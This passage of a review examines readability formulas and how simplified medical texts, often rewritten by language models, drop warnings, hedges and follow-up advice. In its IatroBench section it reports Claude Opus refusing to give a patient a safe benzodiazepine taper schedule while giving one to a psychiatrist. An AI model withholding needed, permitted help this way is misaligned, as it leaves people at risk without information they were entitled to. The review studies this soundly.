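Much of the older case against formulas rests on a 1976 review by the readability researcher George Klare. According to Bruce and colleagues, Klare looked at 65 studies that compared formula scores with readers' performance, and 39 of them found a positive correlation. Among the studies that measured comprehension rather than reading speed, only half found one. Klare also noted that journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the true proportion may be lower.

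How bad this is depends on what counted as a positive result. If the correlation had to be statistically significant, half is a respectable share, because a formula unrelated to comprehension would reach significance in only a few studies in a hundred. If any correlation above zero counted, we would expect about half by chance. Bruce and colleagues don't specify which criterion was used. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) also cite Klare's review for the claim that formulas fail to predict comprehension, so their article adds little independent evidence.

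Bruce and colleagues also cite a 1957 study in which 171 naval cadets rated nine sets of instructions for "understandability". The instructions that Flesch Reading Ease scored as easier tended to get worse ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. With only nine texts, though, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The cadets took no test, so the study measured only how easy they thought the instructions were to understand.

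A 1979 study of jury instructions is relevant to patient leaflets because jurors, like patients, have to apply what they are told. Researchers rewrote the instructions and tested how well people understood them. Bruce and colleagues report that the readability scores of the new versions had little to do with how well jurors understood them. Rewriting may still have helped, but the score was a poor guide to which rewrites worked.

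Bruce and colleagues describe a children's book, *Don't Forget the Bacon*, that scores at grade 2.7 on the Spache formula. The sentences are short and the words are easy, yet some fourth-graders find the book difficult. A boy keeps repeating a shopping list, and readers have to work out when he is trying to remember it and when he is trying to find his mistake. Similarly, a patient may know every word in a dosing schedule and still lose track of which dose comes next.

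Alice Davison and Robert Kantor (1982) studied texts that editors had adapted for weaker readers. They concluded that adaptations worked best when the editor behaved as "a conscientious writer" rather than trying to fit a formula. Good editors made changes that a formula would not reward, such as putting ideas in a more logical order or allowing for what readers already knew. Davison and Kantor called for experiments to establish what makes a text readable, so their conclusion is better seen as expert judgement about the edits than as a measurement of readers.

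### Writing for the score

Even a strong correlation between scores and comprehension would not show that lowering a text's score helps its readers. Writers who care about their readers tend to use short words, and they also explain terms, put steps in order and cut digressions. In ordinary texts, short words may partly be a sign of this other work. A rewrite that only shortens the words lowers the score without making the other improvements.

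Bruce and colleagues list several conditions for a readability formula to be valid, including that the text is "honestly written", meaning that the writer had some purpose other than satisfying the formula. A grade-level target puts that condition at risk because it gives every writer a reason to think about the formula.

Tanprasert and Kauchak's experiment with random full stops shows that a little tampering can make a simplification system look better. They compared the output of five systems, one of which scored best on the two other automatic measures but not on Flesch-Kincaid. Inserting a random full stop in one in ten of its sentences gave it the best Flesch-Kincaid score as well. One of its other scores fell from 0.237 to 0.233 and the other barely changed, so a researcher looking at all three would have concluded that the system had improved.

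Tanprasert and Kauchak also note that the formula's designers assumed a human writer who makes few errors. They recommend reporting average sentence length and word length separately to describe what a system does, rather than combining them into a grade to rank systems. A hospital could do the same with its leaflets. If the average sentence fell from 18 words to 9, an editor would know to check whether any caveats were lost when sentences were split.

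### When formulas and calculators disagree

A hospital that sets a sixth-grade target also has to choose a formula, because formulas can give the same text very different grades. The summary about the breath test is at grade 8.7 on Spache, 12.7 on Coleman-Liau, 13.9 on Flesch-Kincaid and 18.6 on Gunning Fog. Spache is meant for young children's books and doesn't really suit this text, but the other three scores still span about six grades.

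McGee's *Toolkit for Making Written Material Clear and Effective* is a 2010 guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. Like AHRQ, it warns that grades vary between formulas, and it adds that Flesch-Kincaid often gives grades several levels lower than other formulas do. A hospital that uses Flesch-Kincaid to check text against its target grade may therefore be applying an easier standard than it realises.

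Programs that use the same formula can also give the same text different grades, partly because they handle punctuation differently. "Call Dr. Lee if you get a rash" has eight words. If a program treats the full stop after "Dr." as the end of a sentence, it counts two sentences, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade falls by 1.6. Online calculators became popular before anyone had evaluated their accuracy or consistency, according to *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*.

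McGee recommends scoring by hand, with either SMOG or the Fry method, which uses a graph to convert sentence and word length into a grade. Hand scoring makes the writer look at each long word and sentence. Both have drawbacks for checking a sixth-grade target. SMOG does not distinguish well between texts at sixth grade or below. The Fry method normally uses three samples of 100 words each, so two thirds of a 900-word leaflet, which could include a warning, doesn't affect the grade.

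### What formulas are good for

Formulas remain popular because they are quick, cheap and repeatable. A hospital that uses the same program and prepares the texts in the same way will get the same numbers next year. Language models are slower, and their ratings can be coarse. When Belem and colleagues asked one to rate school science texts from 0 to 100, 81% of its scores were one of three values.

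AHRQ advises against using a grade to judge a text's overall suitability but calls formulas a good tool for alerting writers that a text is too difficult. It suggests reading scores as broad ranges, with fourth to sixth grade as easy, seventh to ninth as average, and tenth or above as difficult. It notes that people usually read three to five grades below the last grade they completed. By that estimate, someone who finished high school reads at about a seventh- to ninth-grade level and may struggle with a leaflet that scores at grade 12.

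A high score is more useful than a low one for this purpose. If a leaflet scores at grade 14, an editor can check whether the long words are a problem. Sometimes they aren't, as with the breath test, and the editor has lost only a few minutes. A leaflet that scores at grade 5 may be clear and complete, or it may be short because the writer deleted the warnings. If nobody checks for missing warnings, the patient may be harmed.

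US health agencies broadly agree that readability formulas are not enough on their own to judge a text. CDC calls them "inadequate to assess communication effectiveness", although it accepts that short words and sentences affect some aspects of how people process text. Indian Health Service's *Measuring Readability* says formulas are helpful but should not be the only tool. McGee goes furthest, warning in the CMS toolkit that a grade-level requirement can do harm because it tempts writers to chop up sentences and remove familiar words just because they are long. CMS offers the toolkit as practical help and does not require anyone to follow it.

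McGee still wants writers to aim for a low grade, but only as low as they can go "without losing important content or distorting the meaning". This condition covers the loss of caveats, but a formula cannot check it, so a hospital that audits only the grade enforces half of the advice. McGee regards feedback from the intended readers as the real test of a text.

McGee asks writers who report a score to name the formula and the method, and to say whether they have tested the text on readers. She also suggests listing the words the formula counted as difficult, so that others can judge whether the intended readers are likely to know them.

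## What simplified medical texts leave out

Readability formulas can't detect missing content, so researchers look for it by comparing a simplified text with its source or with a list of what patients need to know.

### What counts as an omission

An omission is content that the simplified text lacks but that the source contains or a sound answer needs. If a leaflet on methotrexate never mentioned blood tests, a rewrite that also leaves them out omits nothing from its source, but the patient still doesn't get the advice. Most studies of simplification compare the simplified text with its source, so they miss gaps that the original already had.

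Omitting a caveat is different from misstating it, making it vague or legitimately condensing it. Suppose the source says, "Do not take ibuprofen with blood thinners, steroids or other anti-inflammatory painkillers." A simplified version that leaves steroids off the list omits part of the warning. A version that says ibuprofen is safe with steroids is an error, and "Do not take ibuprofen with some medicines" is vague. A version that keeps all three drug groups but uses fewer words is legitimate condensing.

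| What happens to the warning | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Kept | Do not take ibuprofen if you take a blood thinner, a steroid or another painkiller like naproxen. |
| Omitted | (Nothing about other medicines) |
| Made vague | Do not take ibuprofen with some other medicines. |
| Made wrong | Do not take ibuprofen with antibiotics. |
| Legitimately condensed | The source repeats the warning three times, and the rewrite gives it once. |

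The vague version of the warning is the hardest to classify. A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, would learn that some combinations of medicines are dangerous but not that theirs is one of them. The vague warning is better than none, because a cautious reader might ask a pharmacist. But a checker who only looks for "a warning about other medicines" would mark the rewrite as complete.

Researchers classify the errors in simplified medical text differently. In *The ethics of simplification*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) separate omission from "inappropriate generalization", where a broader term distorts the meaning of a disease or body part, and from "incorrect conversion", where the meaning changes entirely. *InfoLossQA* (2024), which covers simplified abstracts of medical trials, treats deletion and oversimplification as two forms of information loss. In one example, the simplified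 text dropped the words "acute/chronic" and changed an improvement in artery function to an improvement in "arm function".

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) counts content as omitted only if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. Deleting text is therefore not always an omission. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires deciding what is salient, and clinicians often disagree about that.

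### How researchers count omissions

One way to find omissions is to check the text against a list of required points written in advance, but the result depends heavily on the list. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used eight elements, including the admission date, diagnoses and procedures. The list left out warning signs and follow-up duties because the study's hospitals put advice for patients in a separate document. A summary could therefore count as fully complete without any caveats.

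In a question-answering check, a person or a model writes questions that the source answers, then sees whether the simplified text answers them too. *InfoLossQA* pairs each lost piece of information with a question and an answer, which a reader could also use to recover what the simplification dropped. These checks find specific losses, but somebody still has to decide which of them matter.

Retention ratings are quicker. An expert reads both texts and scores completeness from 1 to 5, or estimates how much of the content has survived. But a single rating for the whole text doesn't show what was lost. A leaflet that retains 95% of its content may be missing a picture caption or the only instruction to call an ambulance.

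The most automated method is embedding similarity. A program converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In the simplest version, the numbers are just word counts. Here is a short leaflet:

> Methotrexate calms the immune system. Take the tablets once a week, on the same day each week. Take the tablets with water after food. Have a blood test every month. Call the clinic the same day if you get a fever or a sore throat. Store the tablets in a dry place.

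The vital warning is the one about fever and sore throat, since methotrexate can weaken the body's defences against infection. A plain rewrite that keeps everything might be:

> Methotrexate calms your immune system. Take your pills one day a week, always the same day. Swallow them with water after a meal. Get your blood tested monthly. If you have a fever or your throat hurts, call us that day. Keep your pills somewhere dry.

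| Version | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Storage advice deleted | 0.98 |
| Fever warning deleted | 0.94 |
| Every sentence reworded, nothing lost | 0.50 |

By this measure, the leaflet without its vital warning is nearly identical to the original, and the complete rewrite is much less similar. Deleting the warning lowers the similarity slightly more than deleting the storage advice, but only because the warning is longer. In a longer leaflet, either deletion would lower it less. If a text has 30 sentences of equal length with no words in common, deleting any one of them leaves a similarity of 0.98.

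Researchers use better measures than word counts. Latent semantic analysis takes account of which words tend to occur together, and PubMed-BERTScore, which Lee and colleagues used, compares words in context with a model trained on medical abstracts. Both can match related words such as "tablets" and "pills", so they should rate the complete rewrite much higher than word counts do. But neither measures how much a sentence matters to the patient's safety, so both would probably still give the version without the warning a high score.

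### What 31 studies checked

Krenn and colleagues searched five databases up to May 2025 for studies in which language models simplified patient education materials, and found 31. All 31 measured readability with a formula. Only 20 checked whether the content was still correct or complete, and only one rated omission directly. That study used leaflets on reproductive genetics, and rated GPT-4 best at keeping essential information and Gemini worst. None of the 31 tested whether laypeople understood the simplified texts.

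Six of the studies rated how much content the rewrites retained. In one, 95% of GPT-4's rewrites kept at least three quarters of the information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. In another, GPT-3.5 retained 80% on average, and in a third, 9% of the rewrites contained truncated text. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what was missing, which could be repetition or warnings.

Similarity scores were more reassuring. All four analyses that used the "near identical" category to assess GPT-4's rewrites placed them in it, although GPT-4 had shortened the text in 15 of the 19 analyses that counted words. But accuracy ratings varied from 48% to 100% across the studies. The methotrexate example shows that a rewrite can score high on similarity and still omit content, though one example can't establish how often this happened in these studies.

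Krenn and colleagues also compared readability, accuracy and understandability in the four studies that measured all three. Each count in the table is a number of analyses. For readability, an analysis counted as a success if the score on at least one formula improved significantly.

| Model | Readability improved | No factual errors found | Experts judged the text understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
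| GPT-4 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Bard | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The table probably overstates the contrast between readability, which improved in 24 of 25 analyses, and understandability, where only 5 of 16 counted as successes. Nine of the 16 come from Will and colleagues, and the three successes among them are the three cases where the understandability score changed significantly. In one of these, GPT-4's rewrites of cancer pages, the score fell from 81.3% to 76.5%, and some analyses counted as failures scored higher than that. The accuracy column is also strict, since Claude's two failures come from one faulty text each. The table has no column for omissions because the studies didn't supply the data.

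### Discharge summaries

Zaretsky and colleagues carried out one of the earliest detailed checks in 2023. They used GPT-4 to simplify 50 discharge summaries from New York hospitals, with a prompt refined over six weeks to aim for a sixth-grade reading level. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 11.0 to 6.2, and the average length from 1,520 words to 338. Two doctors scored the new versions at 81% for understandability, compared with 13% for the originals.

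Resident physicians then compared each new version with its original, with two reviewers per summary. They rated the summary entirely complete in 56 of the 100 reviews and completely correct in 54. They raised a possible safety concern in 18. In the 46 reviews where they found an inaccuracy, the main problem was omission in 24 and invented content in only four. When the patient had undergone a procedure, they found the account of it incomplete in 40% of reviews. The two reviewers of a summary agreed on whether it was completely correct only 48% of the time.

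Zaretsky and colleagues blame much of the omission on their prompt, which they had optimised for readability and understandability, for example by limiting the number of words. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare it with a prompt that ignored readability. They also capped the summaries at one page and chose to leave out diagnostic studies. One reviewer raised a safety concern because a summary didn't mention two nonspecific findings on a scan, but that omission may have come from those choices rather than from the reading level.

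The team considered omissions less dangerous than invented details, because patients can still get the original summary. This seems too optimistic for the patients who most need a simple version. They would have to find the missing item in 1,500 words written at an eleventh-grade level, without knowing that anything was missing.

Simplified text also seems to leave out less when the model works through the original in segments. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, heart specialists agreed that the simplified text was complete in 92% of ratings when the model worked in segments and 78% when it rewrote the whole summary at once, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Ratings for harmlessness (88% against 83%) and comprehensibility (97% against 88%) were also somewhat better with segments, but neither difference was statistically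 significant. Only correctness was rated lower, at 80% against 85%.

### Radiology reports

A radiology report is a doctor's account of a scan, written for another doctor. Many patients can now read theirs online, and researchers have tested simplification more thoroughly on these reports than on leaflets.

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing whether lowering the reading grade causes a loss of information. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 500 CT and MRI reports at every grade from 1 to 17, and ten radiologists rated versions of their own reports. Accuracy was stable between grades 13 and 11 and significantly lower below grade 11. In 20% of the reports rewritten at seventh grade, the radiologists found inaccuracies that could change how doctors manage the patient. These were mainly omissions, incorrect conversions or inappropriate generalizations.

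This design is strong because only the requested grade changes, while the model and the source stay the same. However, grade 11 is not a natural limit, because the accuracy score was a sum of scores for meaning, word choice and grammar, and the point where a drop becomes statistically significant depends partly on the number of reports. The prompt specified only a reading level and did not include an instruction to keep every finding.

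*FactPICO* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in plain-language summaries of medical trials. Summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 were simpler but less factual than those by Alpaca, an early open model. This is weaker evidence because the models differ in much more than how far they simplify.

The main evidence that simplified reports can remain complete is a meta-analysis of 38 studies and 12,922 simplified reports, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.53 out of 5 for completeness on average, and patients and other laypeople found them much easier to understand than the originals (4.04 against 2.16). The average Flesch-Kincaid grade of CT reports fell from 13.4 to 7.3. About 7.2% of the simplified reports had errors, including missing information, and 0.9% had clinically significant ones.

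Reading level is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9% and the 20% that Lee and colleagues found, since both figures come from text at around seventh grade. The standards differ, and an inaccuracy with the potential to change management is a lower threshold than an error that a reviewer calls clinically significant. Radiologists checking their own reports may also notice more. The 0.9% comes from only two studies, and Alabed and colleagues warn that results varied widely between studies. Clinicians in the pooled studies were less sure that the reports were free of potential harm (3.79 out of 5) than that they were complete.

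Length may partly explain why simplified radiology reports get good ratings for completeness. The originals that Lee and colleagues used had a median of only 88 words, so they had little to cut but needed a lot of explanation. Alabed and colleagues note that the models often made reports longer by adding definitions and analogies. In *Enhancing Physician-Patient Communication in Oncology Using GPT-4 Through Simplified Radiology Reports*, the average length rose from 819 words to 1,026. Leaflets and discharge summaries usually get shorter when simplified, so the good ratings for radiology may not carry over to them.

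*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer, half of whom received a version of their CT report simplified by Llama 3.3 70B. A radiologist had to review every simplified report. The average reading grade level was 8.9 for the simplified reports and 13.7 for the standard ones. According to the oncology newspaper The ASCO Post, the reviewers found omissions in 7% of the simplified reports and factual errors in 6%, with severe omissions in 4% and severe errors in 4%. If these 4% figures refer to all simplified reports, as seems likely, more than half of the reports with omissions had severe ones.

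Counts of omissions also depend on what reviewers consider minor. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* tested 100 simplified CT reports of patients with colorectal cancer. Reviewers found that no report had lost a cancer finding or anything else a doctor would act on, but 39% had lost an incidental finding. Most of these findings were changes after surgery, kidney cysts or enlarged organs, but 6% of reports had lost a lung lesion. The reviewers rated the clinical impact of all these omissions as low. That may be right for each patient, but colorectal cancer often spreads to the lungs, so a patient might want to know about the lesion.

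Patients can rarely judge whether a simplified text is complete. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients were satisfied with the level of detail in 98% of their responses. Radiologists, who could compare the summaries with the findings, said that 83% of the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well.

Even expert ratings of completeness can be hard to interpret. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* compared short summaries with full-length simplified versions of the same reports. For the 30 lung cancer reports, radiologists rated the summaries as more complete. Either the longer versions had lost something that the summaries kept, or the radiologists were partly rating how easily they could find the main points.

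### Patient leaflets

Studies of leaflets tend to check accuracy and assume that completeness follows. Romoff, Brunette and colleagues (2025), in *The role of large language models in improving the readability*, asked three chatbots to summarise 19 articles, averaging 1,269 words, on spine conditions and treatments. They then twice said they didn't understand and asked the chatbots for clarification. Two doctors rated accuracy on a three-point scale, and it remained acceptable throughout, but nobody rated completeness.

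The first summaries were on average more than 1,000 words shorter than the originals, a cut of at least 80%, yet their Flesch-Kincaid grade was 1.2 to 1.6 higher. The grade fell below the original's only after the requests for clarification, which removed little more text. In this study, most of the cutting therefore came from the request to summarise, not from any attempt to lower the grade. When a hospital requests a "short, simple" leaflet, asking for a short one may do more damage than asking for a simple one.

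Will and colleagues' check could also miss important omissions. Two team members in nonclinical roles first compared each rewrite with its original, and a doctor looked only at texts that one of them had flagged. A layperson can notice that "sometimes painful" has become "won't hurt you", but will find it much harder to recognize that a missing sentence was clinically important.

In the most extreme case, a model's output met the readability target but contained none of the original article's content. Aich, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language models in digital psychiatry*, asked five models to rewrite 25 health articles at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6, using at least 200 words. For one article on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Llama 3 produced a long string of punctuation marks and other symbols, which scored below grade 6.

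*Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) cites an analysis by Tariq and colleagues in which about 21% of ChatGPT's simplifications of a medical text omitted key facts. The 20% figure for the seventh-grade radiology reports measures something different, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

The best evidence that text can be written at a lower reading level without becoming less complete comes from a study of rare eye diseases. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots to write two paragraphs on each of ten retinal conditions, first with no reading level specified and then at a seventh-grade level. Three retina surgeons rated completeness from 1 to 5.

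| Chatbot | Average grade, no level requested | Average grade, seventh requested | Completeness, no level requested | Completeness, seventh requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.1 | 10.3 | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 7.9 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Copilot | 14.6 | 10.8 | 3.95 | 3.80 |

None of the drops in completeness was statistically significant. But with 30 ratings per cell, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.4 points even if all the ratings are independent, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Only Gemini came near a seventh-grade level. Both versions also had the same two-paragraph limit, so the lower grade level did not come with a much tighter length limit. This fits the results for spine articles, where length rather than grade level seemed to cause the losses.

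The surgeons most often criticised the seventh-grade versions for leaving out long-term surveillance, the regular eye checks that some of these patients need for years. They also listed it among the gaps in the versions with no requested grade level, so the chatbots seem to omit it regardless of reading level.

### Finding and grading omissions

Most of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better. In the radiology meta-analysis, GPT-4 had an average accuracy rating of 4.77, compared with 4.09 for GPT-3.5. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, published in July 2026, reports that newer models have reduced the risks found in earlier discharge materials. However, studies of summaries written for clinicians suggest that models still omit information. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026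 evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements.

Invented statements are easier to find than omissions because a checker can look up each of the summary's claims in the record. To find an omission, the checker has to read the whole record and decide what the summary should have included. Lin and colleagues built a program, OmitEHR, that learns from past practice what to include. It works on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay for other clinicians.

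1. For 5,000 past admissions, a language model labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes according to whether the doctor's own summary had stated it, indirectly reflected it or left it out.
2. A smaller model learned from most of these labels to predict how likely a doctor is to include a given sentence.
3. For a new admission, this model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
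4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. The program lists the uncovered ones as possible omissions.

OmitEHR takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. To test it, two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed 56% of the candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. When a language model judged importance instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both doctors confirmed.

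Those numbers suggest that omissions are common in summaries by a fairly recent model, although condensing hundreds of sentences of notes is harder than simplifying a leaflet. They don't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed. The program checks only the top 100 sentences, which in a separate test contained only about half of those labelled as salient. The doctors also saw no decoys (sentences that the summary did cover), so nobody knows how often they would have confirmed a false alarm.

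If doctors have habitually left a type of caveat out of their summaries, a program trained on those summaries learns to treat it as unimportant. A version for patient leaflets would need examples from writers who reliably included the warnings.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) grades omissions by harm instead of counting them. In each of its 60 scenarios, a person needs specific medical help. The omission score runs from 0, when the answer gives the person a workable way forward, to 4, when the model refuses to engage. An answer scores 3 if it only points to help the person has already said they can't get. Gringras, a doctor, multiplies this score by a weight for urgency, from 1 for situations where caution is correct to 4 for most emergencies. Each scenario also has a list of six to eight critical actions, which the evaluator marks as present, partial or missing.

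IatroBench concerns a different cause of omission. Its models were answering questions, not simplifying text, and they often had the information they left out. In one scenario, a patient with ten days of alprazolam left asks how to reduce the dose safely, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers to the patient, but gave one in all five to a psychiatrist asking about a similar case. Gringras suggests that safety training penalises dangerous statements much more than dangerous omissions. The benchmark's omission rates are therefore weak evidence about leaflets, but its method of weighting omissions by harm could be useful for them. The methotrexate leaflet would then lose far more points for omitting the fever warning than for omitting the storage advice.

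The benchmark also shows how a scoring rule can hide omissions. Of 551 answers that a detailed evaluation marked as causing some omission harm, an automated judge with a simpler rubric gave 87% a score of zero. Doctors who used the simpler rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which allows a score of at most 1 for a refusal that refers the person to help they can use. A leaflet rubric that gave credit for "ask your doctor" would have the same fault. The detailed evaluation also has a weakness, because the evaluator was Claude Opus 4.6 and one of the models it graded was Claude Opus.

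### Which caveats go missing

No study in this group counts losses by type of caveat, so any ranking of which types are lost most often is tentative. The evidence of loss is strongest for follow-up advice. Retina surgeons noticed missing surveillance advice with and without a grade-level target, and the incidental findings missing from simplified CT reports are often the reason for a later scan. Such content usually comes at the end of a text and concerns something that has not happened yet, which may be why models omit it when space is limited.

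Exceptions and limits within a sentence also seem easy to lose. The trial abstract lost "acute/chronic", and in a stroke leaflet the therapist became "your helper". In both cases the sentence is still there, so a reviewer checking that each topic is covered would find nothing missing.

There is very little evidence on whether simplified texts leave out contraindications and dose conditions. Radiology reports seldom contain them, and the discharge summaries from New York left patient instructions to another document. Of the 31 studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt with surgery and seven with eye conditions, and none was mainly about medicines. Researchers have therefore tested simplification least on the texts where a missing line could most directly lead to an overdose or a dangerous drug combination.

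## What happens to hedges and qualifiers

A simplified text can cover every topic in its source and still overstate the claims. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug "may help some adults with severe asthma", and a rewrite changes this to "helps people with asthma". The rewrite keeps the drug, the disease and the benefit, but makes the benefit sound more certain and apply to more people.

The words and numbers that limit a claim are its qualifiers. Four kinds matter most in medical text.

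| Kind of qualifier | Claim with the qualifier | Claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on certainty | The shadow on your scan may be due to lung disease. | The shadow on your scan is due to lung disease. |
| Limit on the population | The drug helped adults with severe asthma. | The drug helps people with asthma. |
| Effect size with its interval | The drug cut attacks by 20%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 35%. | The drug cuts attacks. |
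| Association rather than cause | People who walked more had fewer heart attacks. | Walking more prevents heart attacks. |

A change from association to cause is easy to miss because only the verb may change. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but in ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". An association alone can't show that healthy choices lower the risk, because women with healthier habits may differ in other ways too. A reader who exercises more because of the summary will probably come to no harm, but the same change in a text about a supplement or a drug could matter more.

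### One trial finding, simplified step by step

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprint the abstract of a breast cancer trial with the drug names masked. It compared two drugs in 400 women. Here is its main finding in one sentence:

> In postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had grown during hormone treatment, drug A may have slowed the cancer slightly more than drug B (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14).

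The hazard ratio means that the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate on drug A. The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here that range runs from a 26% lower rate on drug A to a 14% higher one, so the trial did not show which drug works better.

| Version | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Qualifier lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| In postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had grown during hormone treatment, drug A may have slowed the cancer slightly more than drug B. | 11.5 | The effect size and its interval |
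| In postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had grown during hormone treatment, drug A slowed the cancer slightly more than drug B. | 11.2 | The hedge |
| In women with breast cancer, drug A slowed the cancer more than drug B. | 4.2 | Menopause, stage, earlier treatment and "slightly" |
| Drug A slows breast cancer more than drug B. | 1.0 | The past tense and the link to the women in the trial |
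| Women with breast cancer should take drug A. | 2.3 | The comparison, which has become a recommendation |

Deleting the hedge lowers the grade level by only 0.3, while deleting the details about the women lowers it by 7.0. A writer trying to meet a grade-level target therefore has much more reason to cut details about which patients a finding applies to than to cut short hedges.

The pressure does not have to end in a false claim. This version scores 2.1:

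> All the women were past menopause. They had advanced breast cancer that grew while they took hormone drugs. Drug A may have slowed the cancer a bit more than drug B. But this could be due to chance.

It drops the numbers and keeps their meaning, which is the part most patients could use.

### How often models overgeneralise

Peters and Chin-Yee ran the largest test of whether language models widen scientific claims. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including four older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, and six in wide use in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from four leading medical journals. Some also summarised 100 full articles reporting clinical studies.

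Two researchers coded each text as "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one of three features:

- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no number or word such as "many" (for example, "parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to do something

A summary overgeneralised if it had such a conclusion and the original did not. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 texts by the same rules and agreed closely with the main coders. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only this third coder as blinded, so the main coders' expectations could have influenced some borderline decisions.

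Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The change is clearest in the medical abstracts, because only 20% of them had a generalised conclusion to begin with, compared with 88% of the general science abstracts. The table shows the percentage of medical abstract summaries that had a generalised conclusion, for the models that received both a simple request to summarise and one that also told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

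| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

How often summaries widened claims depended heavily on the model. Neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor any of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Summaries rarely narrowed claims. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the claim in 48% of summaries of medical abstracts and narrowed it in 3%.

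Peters and Chin-Yee write that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. This is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries, or about four and a half times as often.

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.9, with a p-value of 0.02, just inside the study's threshold of 0.025. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope, so a model could follow it and still widen the claim. A prompt telling the models to take a deep breath and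 work step by step made no significant difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise new research for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. Specialists writing for other specialists set a high standard, and press officers or leaflet writers might do no better than the models.

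Some of the changes counted in these percentages matter more than others. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and the time limit, and added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion it was summarising. But the coding also counted a summary in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that shedding of the herpes virus "is common" after a first infection, where the abstract had "was frequent". That change would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each broader claim was justified. The present tense is hard to avoid in a patient leaflet, and they accept that it can help the public see what a result means for them now.

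Nobody asked the models in the study for simple language or a specific reading level, so a readability target cannot explain the broader claims.

### Newer models

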